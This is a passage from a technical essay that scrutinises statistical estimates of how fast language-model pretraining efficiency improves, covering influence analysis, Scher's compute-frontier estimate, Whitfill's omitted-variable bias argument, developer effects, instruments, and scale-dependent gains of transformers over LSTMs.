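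They describe this correlation as not very strong, but its effect grows with the size of the family. When k models have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.45, 14 models are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, three are equivalent to 1.6, and a family of any size is equivalent to at most 2.2. The 14 OPT models are therefore hardly better than three for judging how good methods were at a particular date.

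Model families are much more useful for measuring the effect of size. Members of a family share a release date and most of their methods, so comparing them cancels the error they have in common. The limit of three models per paper discards some of this evidence. The alternative fit uses all of it, which may be one reason its parameter exponent is higher, at 0.120 instead of 0.083.

The median doubling time was 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months, which Ho and colleagues call consistent with their main result. In months, this interval is about as wide as the preferred model's, which is 3.3 to 11.3. But when both are converted to yearly efficiency gains, the preferred model's interval is 2.1× to 12×, and this check's is 2.3× to about 260×. The standard errors of three of the four main coefficients are also three to four times as large. The check therefore supports the claim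 that methods improved quickly, but it estimates the rate much less precisely.

### Why cross-validation does not measure influence

Ho and colleagues' leave-one-out cross-validation looks like a test of influence, because it refits the formula without each model in turn. It records how well the refitted formula predicts the missing model, though, not how much the doubling time changes. Penn State's name for such an error is a deleted residual. In a linear regression, the two quantities have a simple relationship:

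change in the date coefficient = (u_i/Σu²) × deleted residual of model i

Cross-validation ignores u_i/Σu², which determines how much each error matters for the rate of progress.

The sixth model in the made-up example could be replaced with two models that have the same date and compute but score 0.12 and 0.28 below the year-0 model. The regression uses their average, so the doubling time is 8 months. Without the better model it is 18 months, and without the worse one it is 4 months. Both models have a deleted residual of magnitude 0.16. If both small models instead scored 0.20 below the year-0 model, and the year-3 model had the deleted residual of 0.16, removing the year-3 model would change the doubling time by only about two months.

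Ho and colleagues don't report how their doubling time changes when they leave out individual models, and no one else appears to have published an influence analysis of their dataset. The closest work is a note by Whitfill, which uses the real models' release years and dataset sizes in simulations to study selection bias. This gap is frustrating because Ho and colleagues had already refit their models for cross-validation and only needed to calculate a doubling time from each refit. Their data and code are public, so someone else could still do it.

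Such an analysis should also leave out whole papers, because removing only one of several similar models can hide how much the estimate depends on them. If both small models in the example scored 0.28 below year 0, removing one would leave the doubling time at 4 months, but removing both would make it impossible to estimate.

In the meantime, the bootstrap suggests that removing any single model is unlikely to push the doubling time above 11.3 months, the top of the preferred estimate's interval. With about 200 models, each one is missing from about 37% of the resamples if they are drawn model by model. If removing one particular model would typically push the doubling time above 11.3 months, roughly half of the resamples without it, or 18% of the total, should be above 11.3 months, but only about 5% of all resamples are. A single model could still shift the estimate by several months within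 the interval, and a group of similar models could have a larger effect.

### Scher's compute frontier

Leave-one-out results do exist for an estimate that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made from newer models. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability fell after a model first reached that level. This differs slightly from what Ho and colleagues estimated, because the capability scores also reflect training after pretraining.

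Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each threshold score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so. These models form the compute frontier for that score. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their compute gives the yearly rate of progress.

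The median of these rates was 16× per year, a halving time of 2.9 months. An average using Scher's subjective weights was 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×, a halving time of two months. After also considering other research, Scher settled on about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Scher tested for outliers by removing one frontier model at a time and recalculating the frontier, since another model might take the removed model's place. The table shows the nine scores that received any weight in the average. The rates are in orders of magnitude per year, so 1 means 10× per year and 2 means 100×.

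| Score | Models on the frontier | Yearly rate | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.96 to 1.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.06 to 7.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.52 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 1.70 to 2.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.13 to 1.41 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 to 3.98 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.93 to 4.22 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 3.52 to 5.32 |

The rate for a score of 10 is nearly meaningless because it ranges from 1.15× to about 10 million× per year, depending on which model is left out. The lowest rate probably comes from leaving out GPT-4, since Scher got the same rate in a separate fit whose data began four months after GPT-4's release.

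Scher concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the fast rates, and the table largely supports this. For the other eight scores, the rate stays at or above about 8× per year after removing any single model.

However, the test removes a model from only one line at a time, and the same model can appear in several lines. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to reach scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have no compute estimate. Seven of the nine lines end on either 15 July or 10 September 2025. A mistake about one model could therefore shift several rates in the same direction. The lines for scores of 30 and above also cover less than nine months each, so turning them into yearly rates magnifies any error.

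Early versions of the analysis gave much higher rates, such as 200× per year, because Epoch AI's database had incorrect compute estimates for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher checked the models that most affected the lines and corrected some of the estimates.

The method is especially vulnerable to estimates that are too low, because it selects the model with the least compute. An estimate that is too high usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach a score. Suppose ten models used the same compute, but each estimate is typically off by a factor of two. The lowest estimate would typically be about a third of the true value. As more models reached the score, the frontier would fall even with no progress.

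Correct records can also produce misleading estimates. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model to reach a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher acknowledged that a week of research had not produced such a large gain. Ho gives a more extreme example in a newsletter for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which implies a gain of 5¹², or 244 million×, per year. Ho says such results somewhat undermine his trust in the method and that the median is a better guide.

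Chen's *Diagnostics for Leverage and Influence* distinguishes outliers caused by recording errors, which researchers should remove, from valid cases that the regression model can't explain but that carry important information. The wrong compute estimates needed correcting. Grok 3 is a harder case because its developers did use a great deal of compute. A later model that needed less is a real example of catching up, but it doesn't show how much the best methods improved.

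One reader made a similar objection, arguing that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 mainly drove Scher's results, and that their developers were widely believed to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expected that excluding these two models would give a rate close to earlier estimates. The reader also thought the method could not be reliable, because it gave anything from 1.15× to more than 19,000× per year depending on the score and on which models were included.

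Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B was on the frontier for only one score, 25, and was not the most influential model there. Neither model was on the frontier for scores of 30, 35 or 40, where the rates were still 16× to 26× per year. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that removing two models still caused a significant drop, and suspected that Grok 3 accounted for all of it. The arithmetic supports this. Without Grok 3, the rate for a score of 45 falls from 4.48 to 3.52. That score has 8 of the 68 units of weight, so the average falls by 0.11, which is almost exactly enough to explain the drop from 57× to 44×.

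The score of 45 matters more than Grok 3 does. Leaving that score out would lower the weighted average from 57× to about 25×, though the median would hardly change. More than half of the "60×" in Scher's title therefore depends on six models released within seven months. The critic's and Scher's forecasts were also closer than their argument suggested. The critic forecast that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

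## Do developers with better methods train larger or smaller models, and does it matter?

Some developers get much more out of their compute than others who release a model in the same month. Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this difference, because it makes the quality of methods depend only on the release date. In August 2025, Whitfill worked out what happens to the estimate if that assumption is false.

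Developers usually test their methods in small experiments before they commit to a large training run, so the size of the run probably depends on how well the methods worked. The regression's estimate of the effect of size would then include some of the effect of good methods, whereas random differences between developers would only add noise.

Economists have the same problem when they estimate how much a factory's output depends on labour and capital. More productive firms choose different amounts of both, and economists can't observe productivity directly. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data*, a 2024 economics paper, traces this point to Marschak and Andrews in 1944 and notes that ordinary regression is inconsistent in this situation, so collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

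### The hidden quality term

Whitfill adds a term ε to the efficiency of data use. It is the part of a developer's method quality that release date doesn't predict, so by definition it is uncorrelated with date. To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill leaves out the parameter penalty and the irreducible loss. The logarithm of the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The regression includes D and Y but not ε, which can cause omitted-variable bias. Suppose developers with more data than is usual for the date also tend to have better methods. Their losses are lower for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data, so β comes out too high.

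The size of the error depends on how strongly ε and ln D move together among models of the same date. Let κ be the average increase in ε for each unit by which ln D exceeds the usual value for its date, and let g be the yearly growth of ln D. In a large sample, Whitfill's proof gives these estimates:

estimated β = β(1 + κ)

estimated β_year = β_year − βgκ

If developers with ten times the usual amount of data also get twice as much out of each token, κ is ln 2/ln 10, or 0.30, and the estimated exponent is 30% too high.

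The second equation matters just as much. Datasets grow over time, so a regression that overstates the benefit of data also attributes too much of the yearly improvement to their growth. Too little remains for better methods. Writing r for the true rate of progress, β_year/β, the two equations combine into

estimated r = (r + g)/(1 + κ) − g

By Whitfill's theorem, the error in r has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln D. The regression therefore underestimates progress if developers with better methods tend to train on more data, and overestimates it if they tend to train on less.

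The theorem has four conditions. Three are mild: datasets grew over time, more data lowers the loss, and methods improved. The fourth is that the correlation is not too negative, which means that κ is greater than −1. If κ were below −1, the estimated exponent would be negative, so more data would appear to make models worse. Ho and colleagues' exponents are all positive, so their results give no sign of this.

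The same algebra applies to compute. In the earlier made-up example, where compute quadruples every year and the true doubling time is 8 months, a κ of 0.2 would give an estimate of about 13 months, and a κ of −0.2 would give an estimate of 5 months.

### Why the correlation could go either way

Whitfill argues that the correlation between dataset size and the quality of a company's methods could be positive or negative. A company with a strong data-engineering team is likely to have both a large dataset and good methods, which makes the correlation positive. But a company with much better methods than its rivals may not need as much data to stay ahead. If it only cares about having the best model, it has no reason to pay for more data, which makes the correlation negative.

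In an extreme case of the second possibility, every developer in a given year would aim for the same loss, and those with better methods would use less data to reach it. Loss would then be the same across that year's datasets, whatever their size, so the regression would estimate that data have no effect, and the estimated rate of progress would become infinite.

Publication may also make the correlation negative, although Whitfill doesn't discuss this. A very large model can be worth a paper even with ordinary methods, but a small one hardly is. If so, the small models in the dataset have unusually good methods for their date, and the regression overestimates progress. The opposite bias is also plausible, because well-funded laboratories can hire the best researchers and buy the most compute. There is no obvious way to determine by argument alone which bias is stronger.

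### The simulation

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill generated artificial losses for the actual release years and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% per year, a continuous rate at which data efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.45, or 1.57, each year. Whitfill then varied the correlation between ε and ln D, ran 1,000 simulations for each value, and fitted the regression without ε.

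The estimated progress was 16.5% per year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% per year with a correlation of −0.5. The true doubling time for data efficiency in the simulation is about 18 months, but the regression would give 50 months in the first case and 9 months in the second.

These figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. The assumed standard deviation of ε was half the average progress since the reference year. If the average model came out seven years after that year, a developer one standard deviation above average would be three and a half years ahead. This lead is large but possible in a dataset that mixes companies with university groups.

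The two results imply that κ was about ±0.25 and that datasets grew by a factor of about 2.6 per year (g = 0.95). With these values, the formula shows what would happen if quality varied half as much.

| Correlation between data and hidden quality | Estimated progress per year, Whitfill's assumption | Estimated progress per year, half the variation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 66% |
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
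| 0.5 | 16.5% | 29% |

Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously. The simulation shows that a moderate correlation could change the estimate by a factor of two or more, but it can't show what the correlation actually was, because ε can't be observed in the real data.

### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill looks for evidence of the real bias by comparing Ho and colleagues' data exponent with one from scaling experiments, which have no selection because the researchers use the same methods for every model. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of one set of experiments gives an exponent of about 0.37, while Whitfill puts Ho and colleagues' at around 0.04. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so if selection made the exponent nine times too small, progress might be overstated by about a factor of nine, and an estimated doubling time of eight months should be six years.

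Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The factor of nine also depends on which estimates of the exponents are used. The data exponent in Ho and colleagues' conference paper is 0.030, which would make the factor twelve. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimate from the experiments was 0.285, not 0.37, which with 0.04 gives a factor of seven.

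A more basic problem is that making the exponent β nine times larger cuts progress to a ninth only if β_year stays the same, and Whitfill's equations show that selection changes both. If a regression underestimates the effect of data, it attributes too much of the improvement to the date.

We can redo the correction properly within Whitfill's simplified model. With Ho and colleagues' coefficients and the growth in data implied by the simulation, the log of the data penalty falls by 0.038 + 0.030 × 0.95, or about 0.067, per year. If the true exponent were 0.37, larger datasets alone would have lowered the log penalty by 0.35 per year, five times as much. To offset most of that drop, methods would have had to get so much worse that data efficiency fell by more than half every year. That is not believable, so selection can't explain the whole gap.

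The eight-month estimate could still be far off. In the same calculation, progress would be nine times slower if the true exponent were 0.061, about twice the fitted one, and there would be no progress if it were 0.070. The ninefold figure doesn't follow from the gap in exponents, but a much smaller gap could produce an equally large error.

### Are the two exponents the same thing?

The exponents being compared also measure different things. The experimental exponents describe only the reducible part of the loss. Ho and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss, so its exponents are closer to elasticities of total loss, meaning the percentage by which the loss falls when data or parameters grow by 1%.

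The next table converts the experimental formula into elasticities. It uses Besiroglu and colleagues' values and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, about the optimal ratio under their fit. The first and third rows are the ends of the compute range that contains the middle 80% of Ho and colleagues' models, and the last row is Chinchilla.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Data penalty | Fall in loss from 1% more data | Fall in loss from 1% more compute |
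|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.83 | 1.03 | 0.098% | 0.094% |
| 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.62 | 0.40 | 0.056% | 0.055% |
| 1.1 × 10²² | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 0.08 | 0.014% | 0.014% |

In Ho and colleagues' preferred model, the data penalty is a little under half of the loss at the reference point on WikiText-103. At that point, 1% more data lowers the loss by about 0.014%, and 1% more compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers it by about 0.029%. The gap for data is therefore about fourfold in the middle of the range, instead of twelvefold. The headline estimate concerns compute, for which the gap is about twofold in the middle and disappears at the top.

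Leaving out the irreducible loss doesn't necessarily bias the estimated rate of progress. If only half of a model's loss is reducible, fitting a formula without the irreducible term would give roughly half the true exponent and half the true date coefficient, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, would stay the same. Since this omission can lower the exponent without any selection, a low exponent is much weaker evidence of selection than it first appears.

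Ho and colleagues had noticed the difference in exponents before Whitfill wrote about it. They attributed it to the range of compute that covers about 80% of their models. In much of that range, they say, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes, even though their exponents are about 0.05 and 0.3 respectively. The table supports this, since the experimental formula's elasticity for compute at 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is 0.055, close to the 0.048 that Ho and colleagues cite from Kaplan and colleagues.

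But this explanation is incomplete. Ho and colleagues also say that the laws diverge strongly below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and up to a third of the range, on a logarithmic scale, lies below 10¹⁹. They say that in their own fit, loss falls as compute to the power of −1/20, which would match Kaplan and colleagues well. But that figure looks like the average of the two exponents in Ho and colleagues' fit, and the right exponent for compute is about half as large, or roughly −0.03.

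Ho and colleagues also considered the missing irreducible loss as an explanation, but gave it little weight. When they refitted the formula with an irreducible term, the exponents barely changed, from 0.083 to 0.085 for parameters and from 0.030 to 0.028 for data. The refit gave a doubling time of 5.4 months, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 10.8 months. But as we saw, the fitted irreducible loss was zero or negative on two of the three benchmarks, so they dismissed this explanation too quickly.

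The remaining twofold gap in the middle of the range could come from selection, from different test texts and tokenizers, or from recurrent networks that scale differently from the transformers in the experiments. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the exponents alone.

### Ho's response

Anson Ho accepted the criticism in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Ho wrote that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is "clearly false", repeated that the error could be ninefold, and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The calculation above shows that ninefold is too high, but Ho is right that the assumption is a problem.

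Ho still thinks there is a decent case that efficiency improves severalfold per year, partly because different methods give similarly fast rates. This agreement is less persuasive than it sounds, because Whitfill's objection applies to nearly every estimate based on published models, including the ones Ho compares, so they could agree because they share the same bias.

Ho's example of two OpenAI models is better evidence. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with about the same training compute. From this, Ho estimates a gain of 2× to 5× per year. Since the models also came from the same developer, neither training compute nor a permanent difference between developers can explain the improvement. Converting the higher score into a compute saving still requires a slope relating score to compute, and the newer model also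 benefited from training after pretraining.

### Comparing models from the same developer

A natural response to Whitfill is to give each developer its own constant in the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, instead of perplexity, so their results also include the effects of training after pretraining.

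Their formula is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + ε

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is training compute. There are three periods, ten major developers, and three groups of other developers sorted by the size of their models. Dividing any effect by β_c and raising 10 to that power turns it into a compute factor. The effect for the last period is 0.692 and β_c is 0.789, so methods available to everyone improved by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, between the first period and the last. Almost the same gain, 7.8-fold, had already appeared by the second period.

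The differences between developers were larger than that. The factors below compare some of them with the group of small developers.

| Developer | Developer effect (standard error) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3× |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 4.8× |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6.2× |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10× |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60× |
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 62× |

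Developer effects explained between 14% and 34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample. This is strong evidence against the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at a given date, although it comes from newer models than those Ho and colleagues used.

The table is not a reliable ranking of pretraining methods. It puts Microsoft's at 26 times the efficiency of DeepSeek's, which few people would guess. Ho's newsletter mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic training data can do. A larger model often helps to produce such data, and the usual compute figure leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. OpenAI's factor is very uncertain because all of its models are in the larger half of the major developers' models, so the estimate relies heavily on the slope for compute. For the biggest proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues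 also had to use outside estimates of parameters and training tokens, but leaving those models out didn't change the qualitative findings.

Mertens and colleagues also looked at whether developers of larger models were more or less efficient, which bears on the sign of Whitfill's correlation. Developers whose models were ten times larger than the average for their period had compute factors lower by 6.6. A negative correlation would mean that regressions without developer effects overestimate progress. But this result is at most weak evidence of one, because it is imprecise and not statistically significant. It would also appear if β_c were too high, because large models would then fall short of their predicted scores.

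### What developer effects leave behind

Developer effects remove only the differences between developers that stay the same throughout the sample. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, a 2026 economics paper, gives the example of farms, where economists first used such effects in 1961. Much of the difference in productivity between farms comes from their soil, which hardly changes. But AI developers' methods can improve a great deal from one model to the next, and developers choose the size of each new training run with their latest methods in mind.

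Even after the regression removed developer and period effects, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If the remaining differences follow a normal distribution, a typical model is above or below its developer's average by a factor of about four. The spread in Whitfill's simulation is similar, although it concerns data rather than compute.

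Not all of this spread comes from differences in pretraining. Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries trace back to only 211 base models. Many are versions of the same base model trained further for particular purposes, and their scores can differ quite a lot with almost the same compute. Errors in the compute figures also add to the spread. Still, if even a small part of the spread reflects methods that developers knew about when they chose a model's size, some selection bias remains. Mertens and colleagues don't report their regression without developer effects, so we can't tell how much bias these effects removed.

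Developer effects can also make errors in the compute estimates more harmful. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, and true compute typically differs by a factor of ten from the trend for its date, the errors lower the estimated slope by about 8%. Models from one developer are usually more alike. If their compute differs by only a factor of three, the same errors lower the slope by 28%. In the earlier made-up example, the 8% reduction would shorten the doubling time from 8 months to about 7, and the 28% reduction would shorten it to about 4. According to the same paper on markups, problems of this kind were the main reason economists largely gave up on such effects for estimating production functions. Griliches and Mairesse say more generally, in *Production Functions*, that economists who tried to escape selection by using thinner and thinner slices of data made other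 problems worse.

Splitting Ho and colleagues' dataset by research group would leave very few models in each group. They kept at most three models from each paper, and many groups probably appear only once or twice. Once each group has its own constant, a group with a single model adds nothing to the other estimates.

In their later study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues estimated the benefit of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. This removes the effects of both permanent differences between developers and changes in their methods over time. But as we saw, their three Llama families have different slopes.

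### What an instrument would need

Whitfill suggests two better solutions. One is to run experiments with randomly assigned compute or algorithms. The other is to find an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use but is unrelated to the quality of their methods.

If a shipping delay left some developers without their new chips for a year, the others might train with four times as much compute, and the log of their loss might be 0.07 lower on average. Since the delay had nothing to do with anyone's methods, the two groups' methods should be equally good on average. The elasticity would then be 0.07/ln 4, or about 0.05. We could fix the elasticity at this value in the regression and estimate progress from the remaining trend.

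An instrument must have a substantial effect on compute (relevance) and must affect the loss only through compute (exclusion). Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they usually have to defend exclusion by argument.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an instrument to estimate a related quantity, how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute when the relative price of the two changes. More productive researchers could both raise wages and use more compute, so the paper uses local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the price ratio. Local wages are relevant because they strongly affect what a company has to pay. Exclusion requires that they affect the mix of compute and researchers only through the price ratio.

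The same instrument would be a poor choice for measuring pretraining efficiency because places with high wages attract strong researchers, who probably have better methods. Export controls on chips are more promising in that they restrict some developers' compute for political reasons, but a developer that can't buy enough chips has a strong incentive to find more efficient methods, which would violate the exclusion restriction. The price of compute changes for everyone at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the release date.

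No published estimate of pretraining progress appears to use an instrument. University computing grants awarded by lottery might come closest to meeting both conditions, but enough of the winners and losers would have to train language models and report their losses on the same text. These models would probably use far less compute than the largest commercial models.

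## Does one rate hold at every scale of compute?

Ho and colleagues' formula also assumes that better methods help models of every size equally, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a 10-million-parameter network must also halve it for a 100-billion-parameter one.

There are good reasons to doubt that one rate holds at every scale of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes many past improvements as scale-dependent, meaning that they reduce loss more than earlier methods do, by a margin that grows with the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues mention effects in both directions. A tokenizer or a set of training settings may lose its value as models grow, while the transformer can be less efficient at small scale than older designs such as the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before it.

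### How a steeper exponent looks like steady progress

Let R be the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum, and suppose that an old and a new design follow different power laws in compute:

old design: R = a × C^(−p)

new design: R = b × C^(−q)

A new model with compute C matches an old one with compute C_old when a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q). Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the saving:

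G(C) = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the saving is the same at every scale, but if q is larger, the saving grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. With these exponents, the saving grows as compute to the power 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

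Now suppose that every developer switches to the new design and nobody improves it afterwards. Compute keeps growing at a rate g, so the log of R falls by qg a year. A regression with a single exponent γ attributes γg of that fall to compute and the rest to release date:

δ = (q − γ)g

δ/γ = (q/γ − 1)g

If γ equals p, the second line is exactly the yearly growth of ln G. The regression estimate indicates continuing progress, although the original switch was the only progress. The table shows the size of the effect when compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

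| Fitted γ | Apparent efficiency gain per year | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 (the old design's exponent) | 1.7× | 15 months |
| 0.080 | 1.3× | 36 months |
| 0.093 (the new design's exponent) | None | None |

These exponents describe the loss above its minimum, and equation 8 has no term for that minimum, so the table can't be used to correct the eight-month estimate. The table does show that the result depends on which models determine γ. More than half of Ho and colleagues' models are not transformers, so a shared exponent probably falls between the two true ones.

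Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes the same argument with an example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and nobody changes the transformer in between. Byrnes argues that Ho and colleagues' method would record an extra tenfold gain over those years. A commenter replied that it might not, because the dataset has many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no progress, meaning γ would be close to q. The commenter added that date and compute are so strongly correlated that the results are very noisy.

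Newer regressions also assume that one rate holds at every scale of compute. In their study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise the score by the same amount at every level of compute. They note that progress might instead change the slope of score against compute, and leave that for future work.

### Experiments with LSTMs and transformers

An easy way to look for scale-dependent methods is to check which models use them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classified algorithms partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models. Such a pattern is weak evidence of scale dependence, since developers of large models may adopt a technique for other reasons, such as making better use of their hardware.

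Gundlach and colleagues trained models instead. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two:

- Replacing SGD, an older procedure for adjusting the parameters, with AdamW saved 1.67×.
- Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each block to before it saved 1.87×.
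- The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%.

Going from an LSTM to a transformer with all the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and an estimate that combines them one by one would be too high.

They then trained each design at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, on text from C4. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at or above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

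The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported 6.3 and 26.) The 7.9 comes from the fitted lines, and reading it off individual training curves gives 5.9.

A "Retro Transformer", with four of the components changed back to older versions, served as a control and had almost the same exponent as the modern one. Transformers trained with SGD and AdamW also scaled similarly. These results make the difference between LSTMs and transformers more credible, because they show that the method doesn't produce a difference in exponents in every comparison. The paper cites a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found steeper scaling for transformers, but it also cites several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures.

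### Extrapolating to 2023

The notable models of 2023 used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, according to the trend the paper uses, which is far more than these experiments used. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total compute saving of 3,360× relative to an LSTM, or 2.1× per year since 2012.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352× | 72% |
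| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The second row covers the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and data to the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues. The last row includes an estimate from other papers that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save a factor of two in compute.

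The total of 3,360× is about a seventh of the 22,000× Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their regression. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of training data, because loss depends on how well the training text matches the test text. Based on other research, they estimate gains of up to 3× from better data and 1.68× from better tokenizers, but they consider both too uncertain to include. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000×, close to the regression's figure. This agreement is weak evidence, since the 3× is an upper bound and the 3,360× could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

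The main problem is that the fitted runs cover roughly a 20-fold range of compute, while the extrapolation goes 65,000 times beyond the largest run. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860× in one version of the check and from 17× to 2.16 million× in another. The paper's first version estimated 6,930× for 2023, or 2.23× per year, and 21,400× for 2025, at roughly 10²³ FLOP. The revision raised the measured savings at small scale but halved the extrapolated saving for 2023.

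The lines may also not stay straight. Extending the transformer's line to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP predicts a loss of about 2.6, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula gives about 2.1 at nearly the same compute. The losses aren't strictly comparable, because the text and tokenizer differ and Gundlach and colleagues' models read only 128 tokens at a time, but a gap of half a unit of loss is very large.

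The LSTM's line is even less certain. All of the LSTMs had a single layer, and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so at the largest width, 384, the embedding table takes up 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. The largest transformer has more than half of its parameters outside its embedding table, because the larger transformers also had more layers.

One layer was a fair choice for the experiment, since it beat two layers at both the smallest and largest sizes. But an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP would have more layers, and if deeper LSTMs scale better, the transformer's advantage in 2023 was smaller than 352×. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings could also narrow the gap, because very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. The short context may instead understate the gap, since transformers probably benefit more than LSTMs from long texts.

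The 3.7× estimate for rebalancing looks too high. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' formula exactly. At GPT-3's scale, the formula gives about 0.2 training tokens per parameter, but GPT-3 used 1.7. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the same change at only 1.25× for models the size of GPT-2 and 1.6× for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

I would therefore trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute much more than any particular number for 2023.

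### What the regression shows about changing exponents

Ho and colleagues tried three specifications in which better methods could change the exponents. Specification 13 gives transformers their own exponents. Specification 14 replaces the yearly improvement with exponents that change over time. Specification 15 includes both.

The main text says that the preferred model, specification 7, outperforms all three in cross-validation, though they "perform similarly well". The published errors don't support this.

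| Specification | Error with no regularization | Error at δ = 0.001 | Lowest error at any δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (preferred) | 0.0480 | 0.0481 | 0.0468 |
| 13 (separate exponents for transformers) | 0.0438 | 0.0452 | 0.0438 |
| 14 (only changing exponents) | 0.0514 | 0.0639 | 0.0514 |
| 15 (yearly progress and changing exponents) | 0.0475 | 0.0488 | 0.0461 |
| 16 (no progress) | 0.0645 | 0.0645 | 0.0629 |

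Specification 13 beats the preferred model, specification 7, at all six values of δ, and specification 15 beats it when each uses its best value of δ. Only specification 14 is clearly worse. The paper's chart, which sorts the specifications by cross-validation performance, also puts 13 and 15 ahead of 7. The sentence in the text may have been written before the team corrected its data.

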